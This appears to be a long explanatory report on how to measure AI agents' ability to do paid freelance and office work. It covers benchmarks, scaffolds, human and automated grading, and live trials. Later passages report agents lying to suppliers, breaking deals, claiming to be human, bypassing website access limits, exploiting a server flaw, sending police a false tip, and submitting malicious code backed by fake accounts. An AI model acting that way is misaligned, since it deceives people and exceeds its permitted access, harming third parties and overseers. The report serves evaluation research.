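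The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its current score is 15.8%.

With so few successes, a small difference, such as the four projects between Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could be luck. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5, so that improvement is much too large to be luck. Better tools and larger budgets for the newest models contributed to it, along with the models themselves.

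The leaderboard has no score for any model newer than Fable 5, but Epoch AI has tested some newer models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the staff's rubrics. Like the scores on Mercor's leaderboard, this figure includes credit for incomplete work, so it can't be compared with an automation rate. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither model, nor any of four others, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

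### Why a client would refuse the ring

In one RLI project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with its rectangular, emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, which is long and pointed at both ends. The only input is an image containing a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications. The client asks for an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and in yellow gold.

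The agent has to reconstruct the ring from the photograph and the measurements, then fit a stone of a different shape. It also has to reposition and reshape the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, to suit the new stone's outline, including its two points. The pictures must then show the same ring as the model.

According to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its rounded prongs looked low-effort on closer inspection, and a client would not accept it as finished work. The rest of the ring is good, but the prongs were the part that had to change, and a client paying a professional for a new setting would expect it to be properly designed. The automation rate counts this ring as a failure, the same as an empty folder, while an Elo comparison would show that it was better than the others.

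### SWE-Lancer: paid software jobs with automatic tests

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in 2025, covers only software. It contains more than 1,400 Upwork jobs for which clients paid a total of $1 million, as Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* reported. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature.

Some tasks require the agent to change the program itself. For these, professional engineers wrote end-to-end tests, which operate the finished program as a user would. For example, if the job was to correct the total on an expense report, a test might open the app, enter two expenses and check the sum. These tests are much cheaper to repeat than RLI's human evaluations.

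In the other tasks, the agent acts as a manager and chooses between several proposals for a job. Its answer is correct if it matches the original manager's choice. This is easy to score, but the manager may have rejected a proposal that would have worked equally well, and an agent guessing among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time. A tester should therefore report the two kinds of task separately. The version in Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer* has 265 choice tasks and 198 programming tasks, so a combined score would depend more on the choices than on the programming.

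All 463 tasks come from one open-source project, the code of the expenses app Expensify. Using a single project makes it practical to set up a working copy of the program for every task, but the results may not apply to other kinds of software. The code is also public, so a model's training data may include the original fixes. This risk is lower for RLI because its deliverables are private.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in OpenAI's first study, although the models left most tasks unsolved. They often failed to find the underlying cause of a problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research*. Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, a page that collects published results, lists 66.3% for GPT-5.1 Codex.

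### UpBench: new jobs and a second attempt

Upwork's own researchers built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) from the marketplace's records, so they didn't have to buy old projects from freelancers. They selected 322 jobs with a fixed price, a single payment stage and proof that the client had paid, and deliberately chose simple, well-defined work. They plan to update the set over time to keep up with what clients want.

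For each job, an experienced freelancer in the field wrote 5 to 20 criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The agent completes the job only if it meets every critical and important criterion. Each criterion must be a fact that someone can check within a minute or two, such as "Must contain between 90-120 words", and may not use words like "professional" or "high-quality".

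These rules probably help evaluators to agree, although Yi and colleagues did not measure agreement. RLI's researchers also tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement instead. UpBench's approach suits spreadsheets and translations better than design work such as an engagement ring.

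Its most unusual feature is that when an agent fails, a freelancer explains which criteria it missed and why, and the agent revises its work in a second attempt. This restores a little of the client contact that RLI leaves out, although the agent still can't ask questions before it starts. The agent also receives the criteria up front, which a client would rarely provide.

| Agent | Completed at first attempt | Completed after feedback |
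|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

When agents retried failed jobs after getting feedback, they succeeded on about a fifth of them. Some of those retries might have succeeded without feedback, because the agent had another chance. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this by having agents retry the same jobs without feedback.

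They also offer a way to decide when feedback is worth paying for. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c, and the finished job is worth V, its expected value is sV − c. A more reliable but more expensive method is worthwhile when V exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4, feedback raised the success rate by about 11.5 percentage points. If a round of feedback cost $10, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. The calculation assumes that a failure costs the client only the price of the attempt, so it would be misleading for a contract or a structural drawing, where an unnoticed mistake could cost far more than the job.

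The choice of projects can affect a score more than the choice of model. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs on UpBench but 1.7% on RLI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% and 0.8%. The two tests differed in the agents' tools and the standards for success, but they also used different kinds of projects. UpBench favored simple jobs and included writing, while RLI used longer projects and excluded most writing because AI was already good at it.

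Replacing old jobs with new ones makes contamination less likely and keeps the test relevant as the market changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance services is shifting as people use more AI, and that clients are combining tasks in new ways, so RLI's fixed projects will gradually stop resembling what clients order. But a higher score on new jobs may only mean that they are easier. Testers can check whether agents have improved or the jobs have become easier by running the same older agent on every new set. If its score rises too, the jobs have become easier.

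## Running agents on work projects and judging what they deliver

The same model can get very different scores on the same projects, depending on how the tester runs it and who judges its work. An agent with no 3D modelling program will fail the engagement ring project however good the model is, and an evaluator who looks only at the pictures may accept a ring that no jeweller could make. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean giving a model the tools, time and instructions it needs to show what it can do.

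### When a low score comes from the set-up

In the first RLI runs, agents had one hour per project, while the professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours. An agent reads and types much faster than a person, but it still has to wait while the computer exports a long animation. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had little of the relevant software. The budget was less of a constraint. Scale Labs allowed $30 per project, and Mazeika and colleagues report that agents spent $2.34 on average and always stopped before exceeding the limit.

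The software also limited what agents could make. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, which the test computers used, so agents had to use the less capable GIMP and FreeCAD. Some agents worked through typed commands instead of a desktop, and had instructions to use separate AI tools for images, speech and video. According to Brand and Burnham, the video tool was poor at lettering, so a garbled slogan in an advert could count against a model even though the video tool had produced it.

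Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example showing a house whose appearance changed between views. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted one that was eight minutes long.

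A tester can't tell from these categories whether the model or the set-up was weak, so they also have to check how each run ended. A longer time limit might have helped an agent that was still exporting its video when time ran out, but it would not have helped one that handed in eight seconds of video with 40 minutes left.

For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Agents could use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token (the small unit of text that AI companies charge for).

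Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, described the rise in the top score from 2.5% to 16.1% as an improvement in AI systems' ability. The July results don't show how much of the rise came from the better set-up, because they don't include an older model run in the same way. One clue that the models mattered more is that, as Brand and Burnham learned from the RLI team, agents already had more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested, and it still completed only 3.75% of the projects. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the July set-up went further. A tester who improves a set-up should rerun at least one old model in it. For RLI, that would cost at most $12,000 for 240 projects at $50 each, plus the human evaluation.

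The tester also has to decide how to set each agent's budget. If every agent gets $50, an expensive model gets fewer tokens than a cheap one and may have to stop halfway. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough for most projects to finish, which better shows what a model can do. A client who wants value for money would learn more from a test with equal dollar budgets. The median RLI project cost $200, so a run that uses its full $150 budget saves only a quarter of that price, and on cheaper projects it may save nothing. The Center for AI Safety has not yet studied how scores change with the budget. A tester could do this by saving each agent's work at several spending levels, such as $10, $50 and $150, and having people judge each version.

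### The worker-critic loop

The July set-up also added a second agent to review the first one's work. The Center for AI Safety had found that agents tend to rate their own output too highly and rarely examine it critically.

One RLI project shows how this might work. Skyline Tree Services wants an animated advert of about 60 seconds, set to a recorded voice-over. The worker agent reads the brief, draws the scenes, matches them to the recording, and exports a video that it considers finished. The critic agent then opens the video, takes screenshots, and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. It might report that the safety scene starts while the narrator is still talking about the consultation. The worker corrects the timing and exports a new version for the critic to check. They continue until the critic has no objections or the budget runs out.

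The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improves results and helps agents turn extra money into better work, but it hasn't published scores with and without the critic. Part of the gain may come from spending longer on each project. A tester could separate the critic's effect from the effect of extra time by giving a single agent the same budget and telling it to keep checking its own work. In the first RLI runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to inspect its files by taking screenshots, and it completed only 2.1% of the projects. Such instructions are evidently not enough when the model is weak, though a newer model might make better use of them.

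A critic also knows only what the brief says about the client's wishes. In UpBench, by contrast, a freelancer who knew the field told the agent what it had got wrong. If the critic can't operate a 3D program properly, it will miss the same faults in a 3D model that the worker missed. The tester must also withhold the professional's deliverable and the evaluators' verdicts from the critic, or its comments will reveal the answer.

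### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each

In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same scaffold, which looks like the fairest comparison. In the original GDPval runs, OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code, while testers used Claude through its public website.

But a shared scaffold can favour some models. APEX-Agents gives every model the same 79 tools, many of which are thin layers over standard Python packages for editing Word and PowerPoint files. Brand and Burnham suspect models would do better with the packages themselves, because they wouldn't have to learn new commands. They also expect an ordinary coding agent would score higher. A model that copes well with unfamiliar tools therefore has an advantage that it wouldn't have in most offices.

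The Center for AI Safety runs each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family. Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, and the testers add little except a tool for operating graphical programs. This is close to how customers use the models. But each score measures the model and scaffold together, so if Claude does better than GPT, the difference may be due to the scaffold.

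GPT-5 completed 1.7% of RLI projects with a scaffold that used typed commands and 0.8% with one that used a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists the higher score. The difference is only two projects (four against two) and could easily be luck, but picking the better of two noisy results makes a score slightly too high on average. Models that had only one attempt don't get this benefit. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing each model's scaffold on practice projects that don't count towards the score.

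A common scaffold that stays the same from year to year is more useful for finding out whether models are improving. Each model should have its best scaffold if the aim is to find out what AI can do for a client today. Testers who can run both should publish both results, because a large gap between them means that the common scaffold is limiting the model's performance.

Safety filters can also affect which model does the work. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a filter flagged a request during tests of Fable 5, the model refused it, and the evaluator could either count a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 try instead. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Counting the switched tasks shows what a customer would get, while leaving them out gives a better idea of Fable 5's own ability. The tester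 should decide which to report before seeing the results.

### What blocking websites can prevent

RLI agents can use the web, except for blocked websites that show parts of some professionals' deliverables. The complete versions of these deliverables aren't available to download, so the more likely problem is that an agent finds a picture of the finished product and copies its design.

A blocklist stops the agent from opening a page at a known address, but as Brand and Burnham point out, the agent could still find the same picture in an archive or on another site. A blocklist also can't remove what the model learned in training, so an agent could reproduce a well-known product design from memory.

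APEX-Agents turns off web search, which prevents copying from the web but would make some freelance projects impossible. In one RLI project, the agent must arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, and the client supplies the song as a YouTube link. A tester could save the recording as a file, but a real freelancer would also look up the instruments' ranges or listen to other arrangements.

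A reasonable compromise is to allow the web, block the known pages, and log every page the agent opens. The tester can then check successful projects for copying by comparing the deliverable with the professional's and reviewing the log. This won't catch copying from memory, and the best protection against that is to use work that has never been online, like most of RLI's private projects.

### Four ways to judge the work

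Once the agent has finished, the tester can use software tests, a rubric, expert comparison or an automated judge.

| Method | Cost | Agreement | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Engineers write them once, then reruns are cheap | Same verdict every time, if the tests are stable | Passing faults that no test covers, or failing good work that the test's author did not expect |
| Rubric | Experts write one for each task, then checking is quick | High when each criterion is a plain fact | Passing work that meets every criterion but looks amateurish |
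| Expert comparison | About 90 to 140 hours of evaluators' time per agent on RLI | 94.4% on whether RLI work is acceptable | Missing hidden faults, or judging by appearances |
| Automated judge | Computing time | On GDPval, about five points lower than between experts | Passing polished work that does not function |

Software tests suit work that a program can operate. In the expense-report example from SWE-Lancer, a test can confirm that two expenses add up correctly, but it won't detect that the total now overlaps the "Submit" button. It might also fail a correct repair because the agent renamed a field that the test relies on. Reading a sample of both passes and failures is the only way to find out how often these errors occur.

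Tests often combine rubrics with automated judges, as APEX-Agents does. The judge then answers many small questions, such as whether a memo mentions a particular law, instead of deciding whether a client would accept the memo. This is much easier, and Brand and Burnham consider the approach reasonable for tests of this kind.

### How people judge RLI projects

An RLI evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's work, then examines the agent's and explains the verdict in writing. Evaluators accept small mistakes in the agent's work if the professional made similar ones. Up to three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides the verdict.

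Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so two or three for each of the 240 projects total 91 to 137 hours. Evaluations were quick partly because evaluators had instructions to stop and fail a deliverable as soon as they found a critical flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as agents improve. An evaluator can reject an empty file in seconds but has to check every room of a good floor plan before accepting it.

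The evaluators' 94.4% agreement on whether to accept deliverables is weak evidence that they were responding to the same qualities. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. A better measure would be how often a second evaluator accepts a deliverable that the first one accepted. The comparisons behind the Elo ratings, where evaluators could also declare a tie, provide better evidence. Evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

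The researchers also rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, and checked the verdicts on 50 random projects for good work that had been wrongly rejected. They found no wrong rejections, so they could be 95% confident that the rate was at most 5.8%. But 5.8% of 240 projects is about 14, and the best agent at the time had completed only six, so the check couldn't rule out that this agent's true score was several times higher. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would have needed to check about 300 verdicts without finding a mistake.

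Rechecking every accepted deliverable is also becoming more work as agents' scores rise. Scale Labs has since listed a score of 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would mean about 99 accepted projects to recheck.

RLI evaluators know which deliverable came from an AI, and their training covers common AI faults, such as unreadable text in images. This probably helps them find real problems, but it may also make them stricter with the agent than with the professional. A tester could measure any such bias by occasionally giving evaluators a second freelancer's work and telling them that an AI made it.

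### How good is good enough?

A tester's choice of quality standard can change a score by more than a factor of two. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale at MIT in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They selected the O*NET work tasks where AI might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

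People with at least six months' experience in each occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 or above meant the work was usable without edits, with 7 being minimally sufficient, 8 average quality and 9 superior. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of their initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems.

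In the first version of the study, the success rate at the minimally sufficient level had reached about 65% by the third quarter of 2025, for tasks that take a person three to four hours. Fortune reported that success at the superior level never exceeded 50%. A revised version, with data collected up to July 2026, gives these averages for all 41 models:

| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
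|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% |
| At least average quality | About 50% |
| Superior | 27% |

By the third quarter of 2025, about 70% of the best models' answers were at least minimally sufficient on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

The superior scores don't establish Fortune's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires several steps, creativity or precision. A 9 meant better than the average worker, and many human workers would miss that standard too. The study can't show how many, because the evaluators rated only AI answers. Its results also can't be compared directly with RLI's, because the models received all the information in a short prompt and wrote a single answer, without opening files or using software.

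The gap between two models can depend on how ties are counted. In GDPval results from early 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie. For GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, the figures were 50% and 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro led by ten percentage points on wins alone, but by only three if ties count as successes.

A tester should therefore choose the standard before the first run and ask evaluators to rate the work on a scale, so that readers can recalculate the score for a different standard. Tying the standard to a real decision also helps. Hong and colleagues held agents to the standards Epoch AI sets for its own staff, who know what they would accept from a colleague.

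### An automated judge that accepted too much

Because human evaluation is slow, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an agent that used one of the most capable models available. This judge opened the professional's and the tested agent's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the tested agent's work.

The researchers first calibrated the judge on four agents that people had already evaluated: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these agents' work overall, so the researchers adjusted a single threshold for all projects and agents until the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge with the same threshold on two newer models.

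| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | About 3% | (used to set the threshold) |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 15 and 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 20 and 45 |

The judge accepted 2.9 times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, and 2.3 times as many of Opus 4.8's. Even if it accepted every project that people accepted, at least 28 of its 43 passes for GPT-5.5 were wrong. The researchers found similar overestimates with other reasonable thresholds. The judge's close match with people on the earlier agents isn't evidence of accuracy, because the researchers set the threshold to produce that match, and because accepting the same number of projects as people doesn't mean accepting the same ones.

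The judge did much better at ranking. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It also placed both new models well above the others. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only a few models, and the judge was worse at measuring the gaps between them. People accepted five more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only two more. With a gap that small, a few different verdicts could have reversed the order.

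### The bathroom picture that did not match its model

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging an RLI project requires the same skills as doing one. The judge has to open specialist files, operate the software and notice what a client would notice, and current agents are weak at all three.

In the apartment project, for example, the client wants photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and have software calculate pictures from it (rendering). GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

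Someone looking only at the picture might well accept it. The client would discover the problem when they asked for a view from the door, or for the same room with darker tiles, because the 3D model couldn't produce either. To find the fault in advance, the judge would have to open the 3D file, rotate the model and compare it with the picture. According to the Center for AI Safety, a judge that can't operate the software reliably won't do this.

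This would also explain why the overestimate appeared with the newest models. Earlier agents often delivered broken files or childlike drawings, which a judge can reject without much skill. As visible quality improves, more of the remaining faults are in places where only a competent user of the software would look. But the bathroom is a single example, and the Center for AI Safety hasn't published how many wrong passes had this cause.

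The worker-critic loop may have contributed too. It was introduced with the newer models, whose workers revised their deliverables until another AI agent had no more objections. Because this removes the faults an AI reviewer can find, a similar AI judge would be likely to accept the result even if other faults remain. A tester could check this by having the judge evaluate the same model's work done with and without the critic.

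OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgement. The Center for AI Safety reports that it agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and that OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. But a small difference in agreement can produce a large error in the score. If a judge disagrees with people on 10% of projects, and its mistakes are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the overall score stays the same. If they are all wrong passes, a true score of 8% becomes 18%, which is roughly what happened to Opus 4.8.

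### Combining human and automated judging

An automated judge can still save time if people check enough of its verdicts. Imagine that a judge has examined a new model's 240 deliverables, accepting 45 and rejecting 195. Human evaluators then look at all 45 accepted deliverables and a random 100 of the rejected ones, without knowing what the judge decided. If they accept 18 of the 45 and two of the 100, the estimated number of successes is:

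18 + 195 × 2/100 ≈ 22 projects, or about 9%

With three evaluators per deliverable and RLI's average times, this takes about 83 hours instead of 137. It is also less precise, because nobody has looked at the other 95 rejected deliverables. People have confirmed 20 successes, and those 95 could plausibly contain up to about eight more, so the total could be between 20 and 28 projects, or roughly 8% to 12%. Having humans judge every deliverable is worth the extra time for a result that people will quote for months.

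Testers should never report the judge's own acceptance rate as an automation rate. It is more useful for ranking, such as comparing three versions of a scaffold or choosing which of ten new models deserve a full human evaluation. When two models differ by only a few accepted projects, testers should treat them as tied until people have compared their work.

The tester needs a fresh sample of human verdicts for each new model, and whenever the scaffold or the judge model changes. The tester can use half of the sample to reset the judge's threshold and the other half to check whether it works. If the threshold has to rise with every new model, the tester should look through the wrongly accepted deliverables for a common fault, such as pictures that don't match their 3D models, and add a specific check for it.

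## Testing agents with real clients, money and websites

A live test includes finding work, agreeing its scope and price, and dealing with the client afterwards, all of which RLI leaves out. Suppose an agent has sold a client a floor plan that shows the furniture, and three days after delivery the client complains that the sofa doesn't fit. The agent must find out whether it misread the sketch or the client measured wrongly, then decide whether to redo the plan for free. When it has no jobs left, it can look for more, change its prices, or stop offering a service it does badly.

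Live tests can provide better evidence of agency than project files, because the agent has to start many actions itself. But a tester should read the agent's instructions before giving it credit. An agent told to "answer complaints within a day" is only following instructions when it answers one. Finding a mistake in last week's plan and writing to the client before anyone complains would be much better evidence.

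### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, built Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can run a small business for a long time. The business, its suppliers and its customers are all simulated, so no real person loses money if the agent behaves badly. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and the main score is an average over five runs.

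*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. The agent searches for products, negotiates with suppliers by email, and sets prices. Version 2 added suppliers who overcharge or switch the goods, late deliveries, and customers who want refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with no help from people. The score is the final bank balance.

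In a 2026 version, three agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy in the ordinary version, with one machine and no rivals, could make about $63,000 a year. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the agents probably have a lot of room to improve.

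GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 went further, breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). This behavior is evidence of agency, since the agents set sub-goals and pursued them through other parties. A tester should count broken agreements and false statements separately from the bank balance, which is the same whether or not an agent earned its money honestly.

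### A real shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included notes, web search, control over prices, and the office's messaging system for talking to customers.

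The shop was only partly autonomous. Andon Labs' staff restocked it and posed as the wholesalers that Claudius emailed, though the customers and products were real.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products. But it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better models and a better set-up could fix most of the failures.

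In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and stock, and expanded to three locations. It also added an agent that acted as chief executive and another that designed merchandise. The shop became profitable, but legal mistakes and manipulation by customers remained problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. CalcSnippets reports that discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added the chief executive agent.

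*Andon Labs' Project Vend* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) points out that the models, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the chief executive, the newer models or any other change.

### Charity appeals and staff work

In the AI Village, which AI Digest launched in 2025, several agents each have a computer and share a group chat. They pursue an open-ended goal on the live internet while the public watches. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, and they raised about $2,000. A later group had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and 23 came. Viewers could give the agents advice in the chat, and a volunteer helped host the event.

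These goals leave more to the agents than running a shop does. The agents had to decide what to do first, divide the work, and notice when a plan was failing. But because they worked as a group and people made suggestions, it is hard to tell which agent, if any, deserves credit for a good decision. A tester can record who first proposed each step and count only those an agent proposed.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a smaller trial by an Epoch AI staff member. They chose three tasks from the organisation's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one. The staff member judged each result by whether they would use it.

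One task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and some features were missing. Another task was to write an article about a forecasting survey. Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and the staff member decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

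The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's newsletter and website, which takes a person about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter, then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

This trial is weaker evidence about agency than the others, because a person chose each task and the agent only had to finish it. But it is better evidence about whether the work was useful, because the judge knew exactly what they needed. The staff member's estimates of when agents would have an even chance of completing the tasks ranged from late 2027 to early 2029. In Epoch AI's later trials with newer models, covered earlier, still no model met its standard for an employee.

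### Why profits and donations are noisy scores

A single day's takings can give a misleading picture of how well an agent runs a shop. In Project Vend's second phase, Claudius took $408.75 on one day, about twice its daily target. But *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's results, also reports that Claudius had reached only $2,649.20 of its $15,000 quarterly target, or 17.7%.

The customers also affect the results. Claudius sold to employees of the company that made it, some of whom enjoyed getting it to do silly things. They may have reduced its profits by demanding discounts, or raised its sales by buying things out of curiosity. Donors to the AI Village may have given partly because AI agents were asking. To estimate this effect, a tester could have a person run the same appeal for the same audience and tell some donors that an agent wrote it.

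Luck can greatly affect freelance earnings. Suppose an agent sends 40 proposals and each has a 10% chance of winning a job. It will win four on average, but anything from one to eight would be unsurprising. To reliably tell this agent from one with a 15% chance, a tester would need almost 700 proposals from each. A few high-paying jobs could distort the earnings further, as they can in RLI.

Scoring the steps separately is therefore better. A tester can record how many proposals got a reply, whether the price covered the agent's costs, how many clients accepted the work, and how many complaints the agent resolved. These measures show where an agent is failing, which total profit cannot do because it combines the effects of the agent's skill, its customers and luck.

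### Designing a live freelance trial

A live trial on a freelance marketplace would test most of what RLI leaves out, but the tester has to make several decisions before the agent writes to anyone.

An established freelancer could lend the agent an account, but clients would then rely on reviews that a person had earned. A new account avoids this problem, though the agent would probably win few jobs with it. The best option is a separate account owned by the organisation running the test, so that complaints reach somebody who can deal with them.

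Clients should know that an AI may do their work. Otherwise they might send it private files, such as photographs of their homes, that they would never give to an AI company. But a client who knows the worker is an AI may offer less money or try to trick it.

One solution is to tell every client that either a person or an AI will do the job, and reveal which only after the client has accepted or rejected the work. The client then consents to the test but can't favour either one, because they don't know which did the work. Replies within seconds could reveal an agent, so the tester should delay everyone's replies by the same amount. The tester should also instruct the agent never to claim to be human. If a client asks, the agent can repeat that they will find out at the end.

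The tester should pay for the agent's bad work. A refund isn't enough if the client has a deadline, so a professional has to be ready to redo the job in time. Suppose the agent gets 30 jobs at $200 each, the median price in RLI, and clients reject 24 of its deliverables. Replacing them would cost about $4,800, on top of any refunds. The tester should also exclude jobs in which a mistake could injure someone, and stay available for complaints for months afterwards.

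Freelance marketplaces may have rules about automated accounts, shared accounts and work done by someone other than the account holder. These rules can change, so a tester should get written permission from the platform instead of relying on their own reading of the terms. Clients' consent doesn't replace the platform's permission, because the platform also has to protect its other users and freelancers.

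**Skill and reputation.** An agent with a famous operator or a five-star profile will win more work than the same agent without them. To separate the two, the tester can vary the profile and the author of the proposal independently, with a random choice for each advert. These invented results show why this matters:

| | New profile | Established profile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the proposal | 2 jobs from 60 proposals | 12 jobs from 60 proposals |
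| Professional writes the proposal | 3 jobs from 60 proposals | 14 jobs from 60 proposals |

The agent wins six times as many jobs with the established profile as with the other, while the professional does only slightly better than the agent with either profile, so the profile matters much more than who writes the proposal. The tester can then assign the jobs at random to the agent or the professional, regardless of who won them, and compare how often clients accept the results. The operator must also log every correction, restart and hint, or the operator's skill will count towards the agent's score.

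### Harm to people outside the test

Unlike clients, the people who run the websites an agent visits usually can't consent to a trial. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified each agency.

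Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the agent's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. The harm was small partly because the police system flagged the tip as spam on 18 July. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September.

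Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch this kind of behaviour. An earlier suspension covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. The company has also stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

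A more serious incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

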